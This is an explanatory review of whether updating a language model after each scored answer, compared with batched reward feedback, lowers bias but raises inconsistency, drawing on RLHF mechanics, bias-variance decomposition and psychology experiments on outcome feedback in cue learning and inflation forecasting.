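# Whether per-example reward feedback trades systematic bias for inconsistency in trained models

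## Systematic error, inconsistency and the timing of feedback

Estimates can be wrong in two ways. Their *systematic bias* is the gap between their average and the right answer, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos heavy. Their *inconsistency* is how much they spread around their own average, which statisticians measure as *variance*. A scale is inconsistent if it shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it.

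AI models make both systematic and inconsistent errors, and developers try to reduce them through feedback. In *reward training*, a model produces answers, something scores them, and the training procedure changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Per-example feedback* changes the model after each scored example, while *batched feedback* combines the scores of many examples into one change. Does per-example feedback reduce a model's bias but make the model less consistent?

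The suspicion that per-example feedback trades bias for inconsistency comes from experiments on people. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, found that revealing the true figure after every forecast reduced people's average overestimate but increased the scatter of their forecasts, with no clear effect on overall error. This result may not carry over to language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. But a similar trade-off could arise because reward scores are often noisy and each one can change the model. The training schedule determines how many scores the procedure averages before each update.

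### How reward training works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe for the method, usually shortened to RLHF. A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the web. Developers then train it on worked examples until it answers questions instead of continuing them. Next they ask people which of several answers to the same prompt is better, and they train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences as a single number. The language model then writes one or more answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update shifts the language model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) towards the answers that scored well. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats, often thousands of times.

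In its simplest form the update for one answer is

change in θ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the prompt, y for the answer, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to that answer. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more probable. The parameters move in that direction if the score r is above a baseline b (often an average score), and in the opposite direction if r is below it, which makes y less probable. The *step size* α controls how far they move.

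Suppose a model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem, two right and two wrong, and each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The baseline is the average score, 0.5. The update makes each right answer more likely and each wrong answer less likely, with a weight of 0.5 in both cases. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, takes its baseline from a group of answers in this way (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*). If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every score equals the baseline and the model learns nothing from that problem.

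The scorer does not have to be a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues also train on mathematics with a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. Microsoft's report *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes using a general-purpose language model to mark each suggested edit as a pass or a fail. A person can also score answers directly.

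The choice of scorer matters because some errors in the feedback are consistent and others are not. A reward model pools many people's preferences before they influence the language model, so one rater's odd choice has little effect. But the reward model's systematic errors push every update in the same direction. For example, Lambert notes that raters tend to like longer answers and that RLHF tends to make models wordier. Changing the timing of updates will not remove a bias that comes from the reward model, and a schedule that lets the language model follow its scores more closely could well make it worse.

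In *online RLHF*, a model learns from scored answers that its current version has just written. In an offline method, it learns from answers collected beforehand. Lanchantin and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree. A copy of the model writes the answers, and they vary s, the number of training updates between refreshes of that copy with the latest parameters. With s = 1, training is fully online. They also tried refreshing every 5, 10 or 100 updates, and not at all. On 500 mathematics problems, the version without refreshing averaged 53.7% correct, while every version with refreshing scored between 57.2% and 58.9%. Refreshing at every update had no clear advantage over refreshing less often.

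This freshness is different from per-example feedback, because the interval s counts updates, not the answers used in each update. A fully online system can pool a thousand fresh answers into one update, while an offline system can update on stored answers one at a time.

*Continual fine-tuning* means further training in successive rounds, as new data or feedback arrives. The Copilot model is a small example. Its developers first trained it to suggest edits near to and far from the cursor, then resumed reward training from that version to add code completion. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, updates its model much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a changed model as often as every five hours. Despite these frequent releases, the method is nearly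 the opposite of per-example feedback, because each round draws on billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions. The Cursor team explains that the objective is noisy and "requires large batches to see progress".

### Three meanings of "dense" feedback

Writers on reward training often call feedback "dense", which can mean three things: every example receives a score, rather than only some; training updates the model after every example; or a single answer receives many scores, one for each step of its reasoning.

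Process reward models, as Lambert calls them, mark the end of each step in a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. A ten-step proof therefore gets ten scores, where an ordinary reward model would give it one. But all ten may go into the same update, along with the scores from a thousand other proofs. Conversely, a user's thumbs-up on a whole essay is a single score, yet a system could update the model as soon as it arrived.

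The question here concerns scoring every example and updating after each one. Scoring the individual steps within an example may well affect bias and variance too, by giving the model better information about where it went wrong, so a fair comparison has to use the same step scoring in every condition.

With people, scoring and updating are hard to separate. Someone who is told the outcome of a forecast learns from it before starting the next one, unless they choose to ignore it. With a model, operators can have a machine score every answer at once, then wait as long as they like before using the scores to update the model. Experimenters can therefore give two copies of a model exactly the same scores and vary only when the scores take effect.

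### Splitting an error into bias and variance

The claim that one kind of error falls while another rises needs a way to add the two up. For squared error there is an exact one. Let t be the right answer to a question, let Y be the model's answer, which may differ from one occasion to the next, and let μ be the average of Y. Write the error as two pieces:

t − Y = (t − μ) + (μ − Y)

Now square both sides and take the average over occasions. The squares of the two pieces survive. The cross term, 2(t − μ)(μ − Y), averages to zero, because t − μ is a constant and Y is on average equal to μ. What remains is

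average of (t − Y)² = (t − μ)² + average of (μ − Y)²

or, in words, error = bias squared + variance.

Two models answer a question whose right answer is 10. Model A always answers 13, so its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its average squared error is 3² + 0 = 9. Model B answers 7, 10 and 13 equally often. Its average answer is 10, so its bias is 0 and its average squared error equals its variance, (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. A training schedule that turned model A into model B would trade bias for variance and reduce total error. If it instead produced a model that answered 7 half the time and 13 the other half, the variance would be 9 and total error would not change.

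The two models also need different treatment. Averaging many of model B's replies to the same question will give a result close to 10, while averaging model A's gives 13, however many replies there are.

Often the right answer itself varies. If inflation, or a user's preference, comes out at 9 or 11 with equal chance, then even a perfect forecaster who always answers 10 has an average squared error of 1. The full formula has a third term for this:

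error = bias squared + variance + irreducible noise

Model A's error against the varying target is the average of (9 − 13)² and (11 − 13)², which is 10, or 9 (squared bias) + 0 (variance) + 1 (noise). Heskes (2025) gives the general version in *Bias-variance decompositions*, which requires the noise in the target to be independent of the model's answer. Noise in the case the model is answering meets that condition. But noise in earlier cases that the model has learned from has already changed its answers, so it counts as variance.

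Absolute error, the distance between answer and target, does not split this way. A model that answers 11 or 15 equally often has the same average answer as model A, 13. It is far less consistent, with a variance of 4, and its squared error is higher, at 13. But its absolute error is the average of 1 and 5, which is 3, the same as model A's. The scatter does not add to the absolute error because every answer is still on the same side of the target. If the same scatter were centred on the target, with answers of 8 and 12, the absolute error would be 2, while a steady answer of 10 would have none. The amount that a given scatter adds to absolute error therefore depends on how much bias is already there.

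A bias-variance decomposition is clean if its terms sum to the total error, its variance term does not depend on the right answers, and its bias term compares only the central answer with the central target. Heskes proves that, among error measures that treat target and answer symmetrically, only squared error, or squared error on a transformed scale, has a clean decomposition. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) points out that extensions to absolute error and to right-or-wrong scoring exist, but by Heskes's account each loses some of what makes the split useful.

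In their forecasting study, Niu and Harvey measured overall accuracy by absolute error, so their finding that it hardly changed does not imply that squared bias fell by as much as variance rose. Splitting error into bias and variance is harder still for language models, because many of their answers are not numbers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the split that works on probabilities over answer options.

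### What the answers vary across

"The spread of a model's answers" is still ambiguous, because the answers can vary for at least three reasons. *Sampling variance* is the spread among answers that one fixed model gives to the same question, which arises because language models normally pick each word at random in proportion to its probability. *Checkpoint variance* is the spread among successive versions of a model saved during one training run. *Run-to-run variance* is the spread among models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, the numbers that determine things like the order of the data.

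In classical statistics, variance usually means run-to-run variance. Hägele and colleagues note that they depart from this by sampling many answers from a fixed model. The psychologists' "variable error" matches neither, because a person gives one answer per case and may have learned something between cases. The scatter in a person's answers therefore mixes sampling variance with checkpoint variance.

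A model can have almost no sampling variance even when results vary widely between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. They tested it with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word and so leaves essentially no sampling variance. The three models averaged 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same Greek questions. A user with only one of these models would have found it perfectly repeatable, but could not have told from its answers whether it was the low-scoring one. The models were trained on worked examples, without rewards, so the result shows how large run-to-run variance can be, but not how feedback affects it.

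Reward training can plausibly lower sampling variance while raising run-to-run variance. Model B, for example, answers 7, 10 and 13 equally often when the target is 10. Suppose that after reward training, each run ends with a model that always gives the same answer, but the seed determines which answer. One run yields a model that always answers 7, another a model that always answers 10, and a third a model that always answers 13. Sampling variance has fallen from 6 to 0 and run-to-run variance has risen from 0 to 6, so the total is unchanged. Someone who has only the third model would see a bias of 3 rather than variance.

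Whether an error counts as bias or variance depends on what one averages over. In one training configuration that Kirouane and Petrocheilos examined, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. The lower-scoring model leaned steadily towards answering "unknown", which is bias when averaged over that model's answers but variance when averaged across runs.

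Something similar happens with changes of wording. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) compares two models that write computer-checkable proofs, one trained with rewards and the other only on examples. On a fixed prompt, the number of problems solved varied less between sampling seeds for the reward-trained model (±1.5) than for the other (±6.7). When the researchers changed the prompt, the reward-trained model's count varied more (±5.6, against ±2.5). These figures are rough, with only three seeds per condition, but they are enough to show that a model can be steady under one kind of disturbance and unsteady under another.

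*Signal and Noise* (2025) measures how much benchmark scores vary with the random starting point, with the order of the data, and from checkpoint to checkpoint. Benchmarks that were noisy by one of these measures tended to be noisy by the others. The spread among the last few checkpoints of a run correlated with the spread from the starting point (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86). This is useful because saving checkpoints takes far less compute than repeating a training run. But the finding concerns differences between benchmarks, so it does not show that a change in the training schedule would move these kinds of spread together.

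A steady score doesn't imply steady answers either, since two checkpoints can each get half the questions right and agree on none of them. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) therefore also tracks scores on single examples from one checkpoint to the next, which comes closer to the kind of inconsistency at issue here. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compare the probabilities that models trained from different seeds give to each next word. After a brief initial phase, the models grew sharply more alike, then sharply less alike, then slowly more alike again, though the smaller ones never fully converged again. A comparison of two training schedules could therefore give different results halfway through training and at the end.

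These three studies concern ordinary training on text, before any rewards. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) offers weak evidence about reward training. It repeats five training routes on three models, with three seeds each, and examines the models' political leanings. The spread across seeds was about six times as large for the least stable combination of model and route as for the most stable. The paper suggests that GRPO may add randomness because it learns from answers it samples during training.

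Unlike these three, *gradient noise* is random error in the direction of a single update. An update based on a few sampled answers points only roughly the right way, and Lambert explains that the problem is worse when rewards are rare, since most scores are then 0 and a few are 1. In papers on reward training, "variance reduction" usually means reducing gradient noise, and the standard example is subtracting a baseline. Gradient noise can cause inconsistency, but with a small step size, the noise in thousands of updates may largely cancel out and leave a stable model. Even a model trained without gradient noise will give varying answers if it picks its words at random.

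### A version of the claim that an experiment could test

The claim can be tested by training two copies of one model on the same questions, with the same scorer and the same total amount of feedback, say 6,400 scored answers each. One copy is updated after every answer and the other after every 64. Both copies then answer new questions with known numerical answers, many times each, and their squared error is split into squared bias and variance. If the claim is right, the copy updated after every answer will have less squared bias and more variance. Any other result would mean the claim is wrong for that model and task. A stronger version of the claim, closer to the forecasting experiment, adds that the two changes roughly cancel.

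The choice of step size can easily confound the comparison. The copy that changes after every answer makes 6,400 updates and the other makes 100. If each update moves the model equally far, the per-example copy may change much more overall, and it may end up less biased simply because it has learned more. The experimenter has to choose the step size for each schedule separately, or show that the result holds over a range of step sizes. The freshness of the answers can also confound the comparison. In online training, the per-example copy always learns from its newest answers, whereas the batched copy collects 64 answers from a single version of itself. Training both copies on the same stored answers would remove that difference, but the experiment would no longer test online RLHF.

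Researchers must also choose which variance to measure. Sampling variance is easy to measure because it requires only more answers from an existing model, while run-to-run variance requires whole training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with the spread they observed, detecting a 6.3-point difference between the *averages* of two recipes would take about 11 runs of each, which was more than their budget allowed. Differences in spread are harder still to detect. If scores follow a normal distribution, detecting a doubling of run-to-run variance with the same reliability takes nearly 90 runs of each recipe. Developers of commercial models have little reason to do that many. Lambert advises them to try several seeds on the best settings and look for the strongest model. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the public sees only the models from lucky runs.

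No known experiment makes the full comparison on a language model. Lanchantin and colleagues vary the training schedule but report average performance without separating bias from variance. Hägele and colleagues separate the two but do not vary how the models are trained.

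## Experiments on people learning from several uncertain cues

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied what people learn when they see the right answer after every judgment. In *multiple-cue probability learning*, a person predicts a value from several pieces of information, or *cues*, each only partly reliable. For example, they might predict students' exam marks from hours of study, earlier marks and attendance. In many of these experiments, the person sees the true value after each prediction, which psychologists call *outcome feedback*, and often makes a hundred or more predictions. Nobody tells them how much each cue matters, and no rule predicts every value correctly because chance also affects the outcome.

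The Brunswik Society (2022) traces the method to the psychologist Egon Brunswik and to a 1955 study by Smedslund. Hammond in the United States and Björkman and Brehmer in Sweden then led large research programmes. Their work distinguishes how well people weigh the cues from how consistently they apply their own weights, and feedback could change either.

### The lens model equation

The standard analysis comes from Brunswik's *lens model*, in which a person perceives a hidden quantity only through the cues, as if through a lens. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, illustrate it with three pathologists who judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides. *Achievement*, the measure of success, is the correlation between the judgments and the true values, in this case how many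 months each patient survived. The pathologists' achievement was −0.001, on a scale where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

To find out why achievement is high or low, researchers fit two linear formulas to the same cues. One formula predicts the true values and the other predicts the person's judgments. This gives three more correlations:

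- *Predictability* (Re) is the correlation between the true values and the first formula's predictions. It measures how well the best linear use of the cues could do.
- *Response consistency* (Rs) is the correlation between the person's judgments and the second formula's predictions. It measures how closely the person sticks to a single linear rule.
- *Matching* (G) is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It measures how well the person's cue weights agree with the right ones.

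The lens model equation combines them:

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It will be above zero if, for example, the person uses a valid cue that the researcher left out. In most laboratory tasks the experimenter adds random error to the outcomes, which nobody can predict, so C is close to zero and the equation shortens to

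achievement = G × Re × Rs

Suppose that Re is 0.9 and a person starts with G at 0.90 and Rs at 0.85. Their achievement is 0.90 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.69. They then learn almost perfect cue weights from feedback, which raises G to 0.98, but they keep adjusting their rule from case to case, which lowers Rs to 0.75. Their achievement falls to 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.66, even though they know more about the task. It would have risen only if Rs had stayed above 0.78.

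Inconsistency makes people's judgments less accurate in practice. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens model studies covering 259 environments, each a task faced by a particular group of people. Mean achievement was 0.55. Replacing each person with a linear formula fitted to their own judgments, which keeps their cue weights but removes their scatter, would raise the mean to an estimated 0.64.

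### What these correlations leave out

Someone who predicts every exam mark ten points too high has exactly the same achievement as someone who makes the same predictions without the extra ten points. Adding a constant to every judgment changes neither its correlation with the truth nor G nor Rs. The average squared error, by contrast, does depend on the constant:

average squared error = (mJ − mT)² + (sJ − sT)² + 2 × sJ × sT × (1 − achievement)

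Here mJ and mT are the means of the judgments and of the true values, and sJ and sT are their standard deviations. Only the last term contains achievement. Suppose both standard deviations are 10, the person guesses ten points too high on average, and achievement is 0.8. The squared error is then 100 + 0 + 40 = 140. If feedback removes the ten-point offset but makes the person more erratic, so that achievement drops to 0.7, the squared error becomes 0 + 0 + 60 = 60. In a lens model analysis, this would count as harm from feedback, even though the squared error fell by more than half.

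Lens model statistics cannot detect errors in one direction, such as the overestimates that outcome feedback reduced in the inflation-forecasting experiments. This is the main reason for caution in applying the lens model literature to the trade-off between bias and inconsistency. The statistics do detect systematic errors caused by incorrect cue weighting. A person who gives attendance too much weight will, on average, rate regular attenders too high and frequent absentees too low, which lowers G. These studies can therefore test whether feedback improves cue weighting and whether it harms consistency, but not whether it reduces directional bias.

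Rs also reflects more than inconsistency, because it compares the scatter in a person's judgments with the spread that their rule produces. If the rule spreads the judgments with a standard deviation of 4 and the scatter around it has a standard deviation of 3, Rs is 4/5 = 0.80. If the person learns to respond twice as strongly to every cue, Rs rises to 0.94, even though the variance around the rule has not changed.

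Rs also falls when people use a nonlinear rule. A doctor who considers patients sicker the further their temperature is from normal, in either direction, could apply that rule perfectly and still get an Rs near zero. Researchers calculate Rs over a block of trials, so someone who steadily improves their weights during the block will also look inconsistent.

Sundh, Collsiöö and colleagues (2020), in *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, describe ordinary inconsistency as an inability to apply a rule the same way every time, because people combine cues informally instead of calculating. They also found people with a different pattern of errors. One participant, asked how much they would pay for each of 32 lotteries, gave the expected value (the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it) for 25 and made large errors on the other seven. An ordinary regression spread those seven errors over all 32 answers,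 which made the person appear inconsistent throughout and systematically biased, inflating expected values by a factor of about 1.6.

### Whether outcome feedback helps

A 1973 paper by Hammond, Summers and Deane makes the best-known claim of harm in its title, *Negative effects of outcome-feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*. Karelaia and Hogarth cite it for the conclusion that outcome feedback may even deter learning when outcomes are uncertain, but they do not report its groups or scores, so the size of the effect can't be determined from their citation.

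In their own meta-analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first block of trials with the last for each experiment in which people could learn. They measured performance as G times Rs, which leaves out the predictability of the task. They use *task information* to mean telling people how the cues actually relate to the outcome, and *cognitive feedback* to mean telling people how they have been weighing the cues.

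| Feedback | Environments | G × Rs in first block | Gain by last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcome feedback | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive feedback | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

People who saw outcomes improved less than people who got no feedback, but this doesn't establish that they learned less. Groups that start lower have more room to improve, the tasks differed in other ways, and some environments combined several kinds of feedback. People receiving outcome feedback were also already learning from it during the first block, so their starting score may include part of its benefit.

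After adjusting for starting level and task features, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback or cognitive feedback improved performance. Task information added roughly 0.1 to the gain in G × Rs, but the same regressions showed no significant effect on the gain in achievement. The comparison included only ten no-feedback environments, so the lack of a measured benefit from outcome feedback is only weak evidence that people learn nothing from outcomes.

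These figures come from the working paper, which drew its 259 environments from 78 papers. The abstract of the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), reports 249 environments from 86 papers and also reports that task information was the most effective feedback.

The working paper's most relevant comparison for inconsistency is between environments where people could learn over several blocks and those where they could not. Mean Rs was 0.82 in the learning environments and 0.77 in the others, and mean G was 0.85 and 0.70. Most of the learning environments used outcome feedback, so if seeing outcomes generally made people erratic, we would expect Rs to be lower there. The learning tasks were more predictable, but the difference in Rs remained after Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for that (p = 0.036). They could not separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.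 People may have become steadier by making many judgments, and might have become steadier still without seeing the outcomes.

Across all the environments, G and Rs had a positive correlation of 0.42, so groups that weighed the cues better also tended to be more consistent. Individuals could still face a trade-off, since easier tasks could raise both measures. In one comparison, on tasks with more than three cues, people who had to work out the cue values for themselves matched the right weights better than people who received the values from the experimenter (G of 0.80 against 0.67), but they were less consistent (Rs of 0.75 against 0.83). Better weighting can therefore accompany lower consistency, though the difference here was in how people obtained the cues, not in feedback.

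### Why single outcomes teach so little

Todd and Hammond's explanation is that people cannot tell from an outcome which cue weight to change. If someone predicts a mark of 70 and the student gets 62, the predictor may have given too much weight to hours of study or to earlier marks, or may have had excellent weights and met a student who slept badly. A person who corrects their weights after every case is therefore responding partly to chance, and their rule will keep changing.

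In the 1980 paper *In one word: Not from experience*, Brehmer argued that people struggle to learn tasks that involve chance because they lack schemata, or ready-made mental frameworks, for them. They expect to find a rule that works every time. Even a good rule sometimes fails in such a task, and people take the failure as a reason to drop it and try another.

Both accounts predict inconsistency, so a low Rs is consistent with both. Their predictions differ for a task with no randomness. Outcome feedback should work well there on Brehmer's account, because a correct rule never fails, but people should still struggle on Todd and Hammond's, because each outcome still depends on several weights at once. Adelman's *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties* compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback in tasks whose subject matter sometimes hinted at how the cues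 worked. When it gave no hints, people achieved more with cognitive feedback, even in a perfectly predictable task. This favours Todd and Hammond's account, at least for unfamiliar material.

The meta-analysis also fits poorly with Brehmer's explanation, because G and Rs had almost no correlation with predictability across all the environments (−0.01 and 0.08). But in the field studies, where people made more natural judgments, they were clearly more consistent when the task was more predictable (correlation 0.52). Both explanations could be partly right.

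Only Todd and Hammond's explanation has an obvious counterpart in the training of AI models. A model that learns by gradient updates also faces a limit on how much one noisy example can reveal about many parameters. It does not have the human expectation that a rule should be infallible, so it does not give up a rule for that reason.

If people struggle because they can't work out the cues' weights from outcomes, telling them the weights should help. Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, tested this on 972 students in 32 groups. On each of 300 trials, a student saw a square or a triangle made of vertical or horizontal bars, predicted whether a left or a right arrow would follow, and then saw the correct arrow. Most groups also received a message every 10 or 20 trials giving the true weight of each cue, the weight the student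 had been giving it, both, or the student's percentage of correct predictions so far.

None of the messages improved performance, and accuracy did not differ systematically between message types. Messages about weights tended to make students follow the better prediction less reliably, mainly early on. Adding information about weights to outcome feedback therefore does not always help. The experiment did not test whether outcome feedback is better than no feedback, because every group saw outcomes throughout.

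In one of the two versions of the task, the shape was useless and the direction of the bars was a good guide. Always following the bars would have been right about 82% of the time. The students who saw only outcomes chose the arrow that the bars favoured about 69% of the time in the first hundred trials and about 88% in the last hundred. As a group they became more consistent under outcome feedback, though never fully consistent. Some of that rise must reflect learning which cue mattered, and without a group that practised without outcomes it is impossible to say how much the feedback contributed.

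Castellan also varied whether the messages summarised all previous trials or only the last 10 or 20. Messages based on fewer trials fluctuate more. By trial 100, a figure based on the last ten trials is about 3.2 times as variable as one based on all hundred, and by trial 200 about 4.5 times. When the short-term messages had an effect, they usually made students less decisive, and Castellan suggests this variability may be the main reason. That would fit the idea that feedback pooled over more cases disturbs people less. But the pattern was irregular, and students who received both kinds of summary, or neither, were more accurate than those who received only one.

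Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, examined why extra information about the task usually helps when cues and outcomes are numbers, but fails or does harm when they are categories, such as shapes and arrows. In three experiments they found that feedback does help with categories if people can infer from it which value of each cue goes with which outcome. A message in Castellan's experiment might have told a student that shape had a weight of 0.36, but not whether squares went with the left arrow or the right. With numerical cues people can often guess the direction, since most would assume, for example, that more study means higher marks. Task information therefore seems to work when people can turn it into a rule, which they cannot always do with an abstract measure of importance.

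### Scores without the right answer

In all these experiments, people saw the true outcome, whereas reward training usually provides only a score. A few other experiments have given people similarly limited feedback.

In *The Impact of Evaluative Feedback on Learning and Performance*, Rose (1974) asked 20 students to predict daily movements of the stock market from the forecasts of three brokers, one of whom was much better than the others. Everyone made 40 predictions without feedback and then 40 with it. One group of five saw the true movement after each prediction, and its mean achievement rose from 0.86 to 0.89. The other three groups received only a grade, and their achievement fell: from 0.89 to 0.83 with two grades ("good" and "bad"), from 0.91 to 0.79 with three, and from 0.87 to 0.71 with five. Achievement correlated much more closely with consistency (Rs, 0.90) than with knowledge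 of the task (G, 0.33), so Rose concluded that the graded students had mostly lost consistency, not knowledge.

The result is striking, but the groups were very small and the grading was harsh. Students with three grades received "bad" on almost three quarters of their predictions. In the two-grade group, even someone using the best possible linear rule would have received "bad" about half the time because of chance movements in the market. Finer grading was also stricter, since a "good" prediction had to be within two points of the true movement in the two-grade group and within one point in the three-grade group. Rose warns that the findings may apply only to severe evaluation, and suggests that bad grades led students to abandon sound rules.

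Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, studied severity directly. People saw the value of one variable, chose a number, and received points according to

points = 500 − a × (choice − correct value)²

Participants did not see the correct value or the formula. The experimenters varied a, the severity of the penalty. A miss of 50 earned 475 points when a was 0.01, and −750 when a was 0.5. Across five experiments, people did best at intermediate severity. If the penalty is too mild, good and bad choices earn nearly the same score, so there is little to learn from. According to Hogarth and colleagues, if it is too harsh, people see mostly negative numbers and keep changing their strategy, which makes them inconsistent. When the experimenters removed the harmful effects of severity, performance improved as the scoring became stricter.

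Part of this explanation depends on how people react to bad news. Without a comparison, they see a score of −750 as failure, even if it is good for the task. The basic reward update for a language model subtracts a baseline, so −750 counts in an answer's favour if the average is −900. Only the size of the differences between scores carries over from people to models. With this basic update, raising a from 0.01 to 0.5 would have the same effect as multiplying the step size by 50.

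Scoring people after every case can make them more consistent. In a simulated medical diagnosis task, people judged which disease a patient had and rated how likely it was. Their choices varied more than they should have, because they sometimes picked the less likely disease. Giving them a numerical score, calculated from their rating and the actual outcome, greatly reduced this variability. So did letting them look at summaries of relevant past cases. Paying them according to the score had a less reliable additional effect.

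The benefit of the summaries fits Todd and Hammond's account, since a summary pools many outcomes and helps a person discount the chance variation in any one of them. The benefit of the scores is harder to reconcile with a general rule that case-by-case evaluation causes scatter. Unlike Rose's grades, these scores were based on a stated probability, so a confident, well-founded rating could score well over many cases even though some individual patients turned out to have the other disease.

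## Experiments on how often people get feedback in forecasting, perception and movement

Niu and Harvey's two experiments on inflation forecasts are the most direct human evidence for a trade-off between bias and inconsistency, because they measured bias separately from scatter. The correlations in cue-learning research cannot show whether someone's judgments are too high on average.

Forecasting experiments usually lack a group that gets no feedback. Someone who predicts a shop's sales month after month has to see last month's figure before predicting the next, so the experimenter cannot hide the outcomes. Niu and Harvey avoided this problem by asking participants for only one forecast from each of many series.

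### Inflation forecasts with and without outcomes

In the first experiment, participants saw a country's annual inflation from 2009 to 2018 and predicted the figure for 2019. They did this for 20 real but unnamed countries, in two sessions of ten. One group received feedback, only in the first session, by seeing the actual 2019 figure beside their own forecast after each country. The other group received none. Excluding 15 people with extreme forecasts left 46 people in the feedback group and 41 in the other for analysis.

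Niu and Harvey measured *constant error*, the psychologists' name for directional error, as the average amount by which forecasts exceeded outcomes. To measure *variable error*, or scatter, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's ten errors in a session and took the errors' average distance from it. This keeps slow drifts, such as a person gradually becoming more cautious, from counting as scatter. All figures below are in percentage points of inflation.

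| | Feedback group, session 1 | Feedback group, session 2 | No-feedback group, session 1 | No-feedback group, session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Variable error | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Absolute error | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Over both sessions, constant error was lower with feedback than without it (0.22 versus 0.38, p = 0.003), but variable error was higher (0.78 versus 0.68, p = 0.001). Absolute error was 0.88 in both groups. The pattern continued after feedback stopped, so people had apparently learned something rather than just tried harder while they expected to see the results.

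Feedback accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in individual forecasts, mainly because some countries are much harder to predict than others. Its effects are larger relative to the differences between people's averages, at roughly 0.6 standard deviations for constant error and 0.7 for variable error.

Feedback would probably have looked worse if Niu and Harvey had measured squared error. Squaring the average overestimates gives 0.14 without feedback and 0.05 with it, a reduction of about 0.10. If the scatter is roughly normal, the variable errors correspond to variances of about 0.73 without feedback and 0.96 with it, an increase of 0.23. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that the two effects cancelled out partly because of the choice of error measure.

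### Fewer outcomes, and outcomes in summary

The second experiment varied how often people got feedback in the first session. Niu and Harvey analysed 388 people in eight groups. Some received simple feedback, which showed the outcome and their forecast for the latest country only. Others received a summary covering every country since the previous summary, with the average outcome, their average forecast and the difference between the two. Each kind of feedback came after every country, every two countries or every five, and two further groups received none. The average forecasts over both sessions were as follows, when actual inflation averaged 1.77%:

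| Feedback in the first session | Simple | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.13 |
| After every five countries | 2.07 | 2.04 |
| After every two countries | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| After every country | 2.05 | 2.07 |

All the feedback groups overestimated less than the groups without feedback, but additional feedback did not reduce overestimation further. In the simple condition, people who saw two outcomes improved about as much as people who saw ten. The two no-feedback groups differed by 0.05 even though they received the same treatment, so differences of similar size among the feedback groups are little evidence of a real effect.

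The evidence on scatter was weaker than in the first experiment. The amount of feedback had no significant overall effect on variable error. Based on the first experiment, Niu and Harvey had expected simple feedback after every country to produce more scatter than no feedback. That one comparison was significant (0.76 against 0.71, p = 0.03), but the difference was half as large as before. Niu and Harvey were more cautious in an earlier abstract, from June 2021, than in the published one, writing that the extra noise had cancelled the benefit "in one experiment".

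Variable error did not rise in the summary groups, including one that received a "summary" after every country, which pooled nothing. The result therefore doesn't show that pooling several outcomes prevents scatter. That group saw the same two numbers as the simple-feedback group, plus the difference between them. Niu and Harvey suggest that stating the difference reduced the scatter by making the feedback easier to use.

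The simple condition doesn't isolate the timing of feedback either, because people who got feedback after every five countries never saw the outcomes for the other four. A fair test of batching would give everyone the same outcomes in the same format and vary only the timing.

### Why the forecasts became more scattered

Niu and Harvey did not expect feedback to increase scatter, and they attribute the increase to people's tendency to imitate noise. When a series varies at random, the best forecast lies on its average or its trend line. In earlier experiments by Harvey and others, people scattered their forecasts around that line, as if they were trying to draw a realistic next point, and they scattered them more when the series was noisier. Niu and Harvey propose that seeing actual outcomes makes people think inflation is more volatile than they had assumed, so they add more scatter to later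 forecasts.

The results from the summary condition are hard to explain this way. People who received a summary after every country saw equally surprising outcomes, so they should have imitated the noise too. Niu and Harvey's explanation works only if a second effect, the easier processing of feedback, offset this imitation. That is possible, but their experiment did not measure the two effects separately.

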